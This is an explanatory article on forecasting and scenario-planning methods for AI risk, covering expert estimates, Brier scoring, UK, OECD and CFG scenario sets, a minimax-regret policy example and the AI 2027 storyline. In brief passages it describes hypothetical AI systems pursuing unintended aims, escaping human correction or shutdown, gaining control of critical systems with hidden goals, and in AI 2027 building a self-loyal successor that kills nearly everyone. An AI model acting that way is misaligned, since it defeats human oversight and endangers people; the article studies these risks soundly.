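# Scenario and forecasting methods for assessing AI risk

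## What AI risk assessments try to estimate, and why it is hard

AI risk assessments try to estimate how much harm artificial intelligence could do and how likely that harm is. Engineers can use past failures to assess the risk of dams or aircraft, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so AI risk estimates rely on scenarios, expert panels, and forecasters with a good record on other subjects. These estimates vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). An expert panel gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments and studies their accuracy.

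The two figures differ by a factor of twelve, but they are answers to different questions. Amodei's interviewer had asked for his p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Amodei said he hated the term, and his answer specified neither an outcome nor a date. The panel answered a much narrower question, whether AI will cause an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by a given year. Someone could hold both numbers if they thought that most of the bad futures come after 2050, or that they involve lasting tyranny and few deaths. Even specialists miss this difference. The institute's own post restates Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, possibly because Axios had explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

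Other public estimates vary as much and have the same defect. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10–20%, and notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports a more definite recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Extinction within ten years would also be a global catastrophe before 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must put the panel's event above 10% as well, which is a real disagreement with the panel by a factor of at least five.

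### What counts as a bad outcome

The mildest outcome whose probability forecasters estimate is an incident that meets a damage threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one AI-driven event, and the median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050. Either is enough, so a software failure that caused $100 billion in damage but injured nobody would count.

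A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive, which today means some 800 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also requires that the deaths fall within five years. Extinction means that everyone dies. Forecasters give the two outcomes very different odds, though people outside the field often treat them as one. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results of a large 2022 forecasting tournament to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Domain experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) put them at 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was thus about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for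 extinction.

Disempowerment is harder to define. People survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them, so a death toll would not measure it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in economic output or population, so that a judge could score it. If AI systems took over while the economy boomed and a few billion people lived on as dependants, that would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, even though it is close to the main outcome that many people worried about AI have in mind.

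Public statements often conflate these outcomes. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that "most people could die". Semafor reported his words under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), although extinction is a more severe outcome than the death of most people.

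Several routes could lead to these outcomes:

- Misuse: a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon or to repress a population.
- Accident: a system that nobody meant to be harmful fails somewhere that failure is costly, such as a power grid.
- Loss of control: AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off.
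- Slow erosion of institutions: firms, governments and citizens hand work and decisions to AI one step at a time, each step sensible by itself, until the institutions no longer need people or answer to them.

How harm comes about affects whether a forecast can detect it. When the institute's forecasters explained how a 50-death or $100 billion event might happen, they most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and put deliberate weaponisation well below. The same causes might not dominate at 800 million deaths. Slow erosion might never produce an event that can be dated, and a question about deaths within five years would then miss it completely.

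### Scenarios, forecasts, risk models and warnings

People who write about AI risk produce four kinds of work, and readers who mistake one for another will judge it by the wrong standard.

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with no claim that it will happen. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios built on two variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability. At most one of the five can come true, so a scenario is not a mistake just because it doesn't happen. It is flawed if its parts contradict each other or if one of its steps could not happen. A whole set of scenarios fails if the actual future resembles none of them and catches planners unprepared.

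A forecast is a probability for a defined event by a stated date. One outcome rarely proves a forecaster wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. It takes many forecasts to show that a forecaster who said 2% should have said 10%.

A risk model describes a causal chain from present systems to a harm, sometimes with a probability on each link. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues for such models because talk of extinction is mostly vague and lacks concrete steps from today's capabilities to a catastrophe. Because a model describes a specific mechanism, it can be wrong in two ways. A link may not hold, or every link may hold but the catastrophe may come by a path the model leaves out, which makes its estimate of the total risk too low.

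A warning is a call to act on a danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Taken literally, this is a claim about what AI developers believe, which an anonymous survey could check. As a claim about the world, it is harder to test because it gives a date but no probability, only that AI "could" kill everyone. If everyone is alive in 2031, Coxon may still have been right that the danger was real. A warning is mistaken if the danger never existed or was too small to justify the action it called for, but a few years without a catastrophe cannot establish that.

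The same piece of work can serve in more than one of these roles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends using forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) much as defence planners use scenarios. Those planners prepare for a possible war while they still disagree about how likely it is.

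### Scoring a probability

A probability for a one-off event expresses a person's degree of belief, given what they know. Someone who gives an event a 25% probability should regard a bet on it at three to one against as fair. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different probabilities without either making an arithmetic error, so it is almost impossible to judge a single probability right or wrong. Many probabilities can be assessed together, however, provided someone can say afterwards which of the events happened.

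Settling a question as yes or no, under criteria fixed in advance, is called resolving it. The result can differ from common sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The question stayed open because Anthropic had already released the models, even though most people would call the suspension a restriction. For vaguer events, the institute uses a vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* counts AGI as existing once more than half of the panel agree that it does. This gives a clear answer, but it makes the forecast partly about people's opinions.

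With enough resolved questions, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

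The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher chances of rain on wet days than on dry ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

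The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports q. The score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when q equals p. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and tournament designers use such rules because a forecaster's best strategy is then to report an honest best guess.

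The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to matter when averaged with scores on other questions. Even a hundred such questions provide little evidence about which forecast is more accurate. If each of a hundred independent events has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none occurs, in which case the person who said 0.1% scores better than the person who said 1%. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe are in this low-probability range, and Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

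A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid. To get one overall number, a forecaster multiplies each conditional figure by the chance of its condition and adds the results. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who thought them equally likely would get 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%. A forecaster who thought rapid progress nine times as likely as slow would get 4.6%, even though both agree on the risk at each speed.

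Amodei has moved towards this way of talking. In a September 2026 interview, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said that a flat 10% sounds like "a roll of the dice", and that the risk is very low if industry and governments take the right path and higher if they take the wrong one. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about policy. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts help, but they don't prove that the condition itself changes the risk. A world with slow AI progress may be safer partly because whatever slowed the progress, such as a strict treaty, also reduced the danger directly.

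### Four difficulties

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate how likely a new one is. An AI catastrophe has no past cases, so they must borrow a class, such as industrial accidents, wars, new technologies in general, or species that met a more capable competitor. Each gives a different starting estimate, and history doesn't show which is right. The forecasters' own record doesn't help either, because AGI has not arrived and no forecast of its date has yet proved correct. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, in which the experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

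Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but feedback on forecasts of AI risk comes slowly or not at all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance: the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the catastrophe. Skill at predicting next year's test scores for AI systems may not carry over to events in 2050. There is also no evidence yet on whether to give more weight to AI researchers or to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

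Outcomes depend on how people respond to the forecast. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has argued that humanity is more likely to rally against the risk as it gets higher, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). If so, an alarming forecast helps prevent the outcome it predicts. Forecasts can also make their outcomes more likely. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent that may bring it sooner. These effects make it hard to judge forecasts afterwards. If there is no catastrophe by 2050, the people who gave high estimates in 2026 may have been wrong, or their warnings may have led others to prevent one. Forecasts also include a guess about how people will respond. Some of the institute's panellists gave lower estimates because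 they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10%, so their figures do not measure the danger of AI if nobody acts.

The Brier score does not reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be left to score them if extinction happened. The rule normally encourages honesty because forecasters who report too low a probability get a worse score when the event happens, but for extinction that worse score would never be recorded. Whenever someone is alive to do the scoring, the outcome is 0 and a forecast of probability q scores q², where lower is better. A forecaster competing for an accuracy prize would therefore do best by reporting zero, whatever they believed. Forecasters who care more about the truth than about their score can ignore this incentive, but nothing in their results would distinguish them from forecasters who follow it.

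## Scenario planning: testing policies against several futures

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can tell them how likely a catastrophe is. Scenario planning lets them start without that estimate. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, test each policy in all of them, and look for a robust policy, meaning one that does tolerably well in every scenario. A single dated storyline such as *AI 2027* can make one future vivid, but it can't show how a policy would fare in others.

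Preparing only for the most likely future can go wrong even when planners predict it almost correctly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was covid-19, and the plans for influenza had not allowed for its spread by people without symptoms.

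### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. He took the word "scenario" from the film industry. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so he had no record to study. He wanted military planners to think through cases they would have preferred to ignore.

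Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell around 1970. Oil companies then usually planned from one forecast, in which demand grew steadily and oil stayed cheap. Wack's team described a future in which the producing countries limited supply and prices rose steeply, and asked Shell's managers what they would do. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Scenario planning became popular because Shell was known for having considered this possibility in advance. Wack wrote in 1985 that his team's first scenarios had been of little use to managers because they only combined uncertainties that everyone already knew about.

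### Building a set of scenarios

Versions of the method differ, but a typical exercise runs as follows:

1. Fix the decision, such as whether to license the developers of the most capable AI systems, and the year by which its effects matter.
2. List the driving forces that could change how the decision turns out, such as chip supply, public opinion or rivalry between states.
3. Pick the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter a great deal and could still go either way.
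4. Give each uncertainty a few possible values and combine them.
5. Drop the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Write a narrative for each combination that remains, including how the world gets there.
7. Test the policy in every narrative, and note where it fails and what change would save it.

Choosing the critical uncertainties takes a lot of judgement. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, began with 25 parameters and kept nine. It wanted each one to matter to large decisions and to be as independent of the others as possible. It therefore dropped job losses, which depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, and public backlash, which matters mainly through its effect on things like the chance of a treaty. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by contrast, separates labour displacement from a broader heading and treats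 it as its own uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Both choices are reasonable, since a labour ministry and a team drafting a treaty need different scenarios, but they mean that two competent teams can study the same technology and plan for different futures.

The number of scenarios grows very fast with each added uncertainty. Two uncertainties with two values each give four scenarios, which fit in a simple grid. Ten uncertainties with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke describes how Hua and Belfield handled this problem when they studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their variables yielded 486 combinations, so they mostly examined the variables one at a time. This is manageable, but it hides how the variables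 interact. For example, an early arrival of AGI might look worse than a late one when timing is considered alone. But if it turns out to be easy to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, an early arrival could be better because the benefits would come sooner.

Morphological analysis accounts for interactions between uncertainties with less work. Planners check pairs of values for consistency and discard every combination that contains an inconsistent pair. Ten uncertainties with five values each form 45 pairs of uncertainties, each with 25 pairs of values, so planners make 1,125 checks instead of examining nearly ten million combinations. The first inconsistent pair eliminates 390,625 combinations, or one in 25. Later pairs may eliminate fewer because some of their combinations are already gone.

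The Centre for Future Generations used this method with nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. It describes four of its exclusions:

- a US–China arms race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research;
- a developer a year ahead of all its rivals while the US leads China by less than a year, with no international agreement;
- powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse of them;
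- no reliable way to align very capable systems, in a world where AI research is not automated and the problem is therefore less pressing.

Together, these four rules leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped similar ones into about ten narratives and revised those after outside experts commented.

Only the rule about the year's lead comes close to removing a logical contradiction. The centre left out open models without misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, and it says it did not consider that case unlikely. The arms-race rule is open to doubt, since governments could start a race because they expect automated research, well before anyone achieves it. A consistency check can therefore remove futures that could happen.

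Planners can also use a computer to find clusters. Katzke's largest example is a study by Kilian and colleagues, whose 14 parameters produced 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used the answers to find four scenarios that represented the main clusters of opinion. The study therefore used forecasts to choose its scenarios, although scenario planning was supposed to avoid relying on them. As Katzke points out, those scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can.

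### Three current sets

The Government Office for Science published its five scenarios in June 2026, after working with the UK's technology ministry and AI Security Institute. The scenarios differ on six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: AI capability, who controls and can use the best systems, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. They replace a set that the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025.

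| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | What else happens | Closest scenario in the earlier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, and defences contain most harms | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly match closed ones, and misuse outpaces defence | AI Wild West |
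| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still oversee most work, and allies share safety standards | None |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many workers lose their jobs, and profits flow overseas | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | States race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems | AI on a Knife Edge |

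For the earlier set, the office consulted more than 70 experts. It assigned two extreme values to each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations, and a consistency check cut these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

The changes since then show how quickly a set of scenarios can become outdated. "AI Disappoints" has become "Slow Burn", because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest capability score in the new set represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Open Frontier used to describe continued progress, with a capability score of 3, and now describes a slowdown, with a score of 1. Take-Off absorbed another scenario about unpredictable AI, and its security score fell from 4 to 1. The office also added Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with opportunities.

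All five scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government. This makes them easier to use for testing policies, because an official who wants to know what a licensing rule would achieve needs a scenario without one. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the earlier set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to stress-test policies. The work behind that report also included a public engagement exercise on how people saw the scenarios. The office wants departments to use the new set as a common starting point for working out what each future would mean for their own areas.

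The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a simpler set that varies only what AI can do. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths:

- Progress Stalls: systems stay at roughly their 2025 level and need a lot of human help.
- Progress Slows: they become useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days.
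- Progress Continues: they can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress Accelerates: they match or surpass people on most or all cognitive abilities.

The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, extrapolated trends, and scored each path on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means human level. AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the Progress Accelerates path, AI systems reach 5 on seven abilities by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve robots and handling objects.

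The extrapolations are sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Researchers measure the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For software tasks, this length had been doubling about every seven months. The Progress Accelerates scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. That allows about fifteen doublings between October 2025 and mid-2030, compared with eight at a constant pace, so the tasks would be about 128 times as long as they would be at a constant pace.

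According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of evidence on AI risks. The paper's lowest path, Progress Stalls, already needs revision. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in this scenario progress runs into limits after that year. But Sarma and colleagues cite a measurement that a leading model in December 2025 could complete software tasks nearly five hours long with a 50% success rate, and the Government Office for Science gives a figure of 12 hours for February 2026. These measurements cover only software tasks, so they do not show equal progress elsewhere. A stall could still come before 2030, but probably at a higher level of capability than the paper describes.

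*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, describes five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In Plateau, the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people continue to make good use of cheap, modest AI. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough and one of them releases a powerful open model. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions that spread online. The two endings show policymakers how much a single event can change the outcome. Arms Race originally ended in open conflict between the US and China, but outside experts thought a long standoff was also plausible,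 so the Centre wrote both endings.

The centre designed its set of scenarios for stress-testing policies, with particular attention to Europe. The Plateau scenario is also out of date. In it, investment runs short and capability levels off in 2026, but by June of that year the Government Office for Science described dramatic gains in capability and much higher investment. Planners who use it now need to move its dates. Many planners add signposts, which are observable signs of which scenario is coming true, because of cases like this.

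None of the three organisations gives its scenarios probabilities, but judgements about likelihood still appear. One of the main takeaways in the Centre for Future Generations' study is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, and the Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. These may be good forecasts, but they need evidence about the world that the scenarios can't provide, because their authors chose them for variety and decided how many would be disruptive.

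### Working through a policy test

Suppose a government can wait, impose strict rules now, or build capacity by hiring inspectors and drafting rules to hold ready. The losses in this example are invented figures in arbitrary units, and they include both the burden of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
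| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Strict rules now | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

No policy is best in every scenario. Waiting costs least if progress is slow, building capacity if it is steady, and strict rules if it is fast. A policy's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that scenario. If progress is fast, waiting costs 20 and strict rules cost 6, so the regret of waiting is 14. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is building capacity, with a maximum regret of 3.

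An official who instead cares only about the highest possible cost would choose strict rules, which never cost more than 8, while capacity can cost 9. The choice of decision rule depends on how much risk the government is willing to take, which can't be determined from the scenarios.

Now add probabilities. Hold the chance of steady progress at 35% and call the chance of fast progress f, which leaves 0.65 − f for slow progress. The expected costs are:

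- waiting: 1.4 + 20f
- strict rules: 6.95 − 2f
- capacity: 2.35 + 7f

Scenarios reduce the need for probabilities but do not remove it. Waiting is cheapest until f reaches about 7%, building capacity is cheapest from there to about 51%, and strict rules are cheapest above that. A government that accepts these cost estimates does not need to know whether the chance of fast progress is 15% or 40%, because it should build capacity either way. It does need to know whether the chance is 3% or 15%, because waiting is cheapest at 3%.

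Minimax regret counts the regret in every listed scenario in full, however unlikely the scenario is. If the government leaves out fast progress, the largest regret from waiting falls to 1, and waiting becomes the recommended policy. Deciding whether fast progress is plausible enough to include is therefore the most important judgement about likelihood, even though the method assigns no probabilities.

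The rule's choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on advanced AI, which costs 30 if progress would have been slow or steady and nothing if it would have been fast. The ban has a largest regret of 30, so the rule would never select it. But adding it to the list lowers the best available cost under fast progress from 6 to 0, which raises the largest regret for capacity to 9, while the largest regret for strict rules stays at 8. The government would now choose strict rules over capacity, although neither policy has changed. Anyone who uses the rule should check whether its choice changes when they add or remove options like this.

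Mengesha and colleagues have tried a larger test of this kind, without putting a number on how bad each outcome would be. They drew up 28 crisis scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI, and listed 65 abilities a government might need to respond. Their method rates each ability on whether it would help, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. So far they have rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves.

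The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. If more raters produced the same result, a government could start building these abilities before agreeing how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use rose to 32%. The team also compared its crises with the British government's five scenarios. Every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so an official who expects slow progress has less reason to accept the ranking.

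### How well the method works

Katzke argues for scenario planning because AI has been hard to predict. Experts disagree widely, their answers change with the wording of the question, and forecasters have no obvious reference class. A plan that depends on one forecast is therefore fragile, whereas one that works in several futures can go ahead while experts still disagree. The Government Office for Science reasons similarly about what it calls deep uncertainty, in which people know neither the range of possible outcomes nor their odds.

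This is a good reason not to rely on a single forecast, but it also limits what scenarios can do. If nobody knows the range of outcomes, five scenarios may miss the one that happens, and a policy robust across all five may still fail. Katzke also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and not in others, and that planners must then judge which group is more likely. The essay for Convergence Analysis therefore recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to find out which forecasts are worth having. In the invented example, the forecast worth having is whether fast progress has more than a 7% chance.

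A common objection is that a set of scenarios reflects the people who wrote it. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 emergencies that US officials used to plan for disasters. Twelve involved terrorism, and the list of abilities that the officials drew from them was also weighted towards terrorism. In the five British scenarios, more capable AI generally leads to wider use, so testing a policy against all five does not show how it would work if AI were very capable but little used. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that law, cost or public distrust could produce that outcome.

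The teams behind these sets of scenarios consult one another. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, as did two members of the group behind *AI 2027*. The OECD team interviewed a member of the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped with the British scenarios. This contact probably improves each set, but it makes agreement between the sets weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

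Leaving out probabilities does not make a set of scenarios neutral either. If an official counts the British scenarios in which a policy succeeds, fast progress gets a weight of one in five, because one scenario in five describes it. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method has this problem. Explicit weights would at least let other people see the assumption and argue with it.

Readers may also settle on the middle scenario and treat it as the forecast. Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, warned against sets of three for this reason in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A set of four has no single middle scenario, but readers may still favour the two in the middle. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. The interview questions did not mention the scenarios, so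 the answers are not an example of readers favouring the middle. Still, they give officials a respectable reason to plan for the middle scenarios and neglect the outer ones, even though the same experts thought a much wider range of outcomes plausible.

Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures that seem probable. They add that plans for harder scenarios often work well in easier ones, but this is true only of some policies. In the invented example, strict rules are the best choice if progress is fast and the worst if it is slow.

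There is little good evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. Shell's success in the 1970s is a single case, and there is no similar company to show what would have happened without the scenarios. British departments reportedly keep asking for scenarios, which shows that officials find them useful but not that they make better decisions as a result. Experiments have mostly measured people's thinking rather than their decisions. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which is welcome because people's ranges are usually too narrow.

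Scenario exercises can also distort people's probability estimates. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists to imagine in detail various futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. Each future came to seem more likely as they imagined it, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Officials who have just spent a day on Take-Off may likewise overrate its chances, so anyone who asks them for probabilities should check that the answers for all the alternatives add up to 100%.

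## Detailed storylines and role-playing exercises

A storyline describes one future in detail, unlike a set of contrasting scenarios. It gives dates, and each event follows from the last. The writer has to decide which company leads, what it builds in a given month and how its rivals respond. Readers can check those choices against the news as the dates pass.

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, had written an earlier storyline, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 storyline could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. This is some evidence of skill, though people remember the storylines that came roughly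 true and forget the rest. The 2021 storyline also got some things wrong, and Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda turned out less effective than he had feared.

### How the authors built AI 2027

AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolations, expert feedback, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved. Its authors wrote one period of the story, asked what would most plausibly come next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They supported the dates with a timeline model, which estimated when AI would code better than the best engineers, and a takeoff model, which estimated how quickly AI would improve after that.

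The main steps are:

- 2025: Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.
- Early 2026: With its coding agents, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone.
- Mid-2026: China's government pulls its companies' AI work together into one national effort.
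- February 2027: China steals OpenBrain's best model.
- March 2027: OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and its algorithms improve at four times the unaided speed.
- September 2027: A newer model outperforms human AI researchers, and it has aims that OpenBrain did not intend.
- October 2027: A leak makes the danger public, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using the model.

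The story then splits into two endings. In the "Race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China, the model designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AI systems kill nearly everyone around 2030. In the "Slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a more transparent one, and the government gives the company much of its American rivals' computing power. People survive, but a small committee holds enormous power.

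AI 2027 describes its story in a footnote as a prediction, not a recommendation, and its authors hoped it would not come true, but readers can still draw a recommendation from it. Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. One critic blamed the storyline for this answer, since an arms race drives most of its plot. Another reader thought it remarkable that a vice president was discussing a pause at all.

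### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Every step added to a storyline lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and with twenty steps it falls to about 12%. *AI 2027* contains far more than twenty claims, and few of them are at least 90% likely, so the chance that everything in it happens is close to zero.

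People often judge a storyline more likely when it has more detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that they had asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of the break alone. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would follow, and this group gave higher estimates. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens in every future where both happen. But the invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine, and a good storyline supplies a reason for each of its events.

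A story's ending can be likely even if the story itself is unlikely. In the ten-step example, suppose that half of the futures that depart from the story reach the same ending by another route. The ending then has a probability of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about two-thirds. Critics who only multiply the steps together have therefore shown that this particular path is improbable, but not that the ending is. Even less has been shown by believers who find each step reasonable, because they haven't looked at the other paths at all.

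A similar confusion affects the date. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in a personal capacity, puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but puts the median at about 2030 or 2031. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. The median can be later than the mode when possible delays are much longer than possible accelerations. A war over Taiwan or a strict law could delay AI by many years, while a hardware breakthrough in 2025 could have brought a 2027 event forward by two years at most.

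For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with 48% left for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance passes 50% only in 2030, and there is a 79% chance that the event has not happened by the end of 2027. Forecasts for artificial general intelligence on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold had much the same shape when the storyline came out, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

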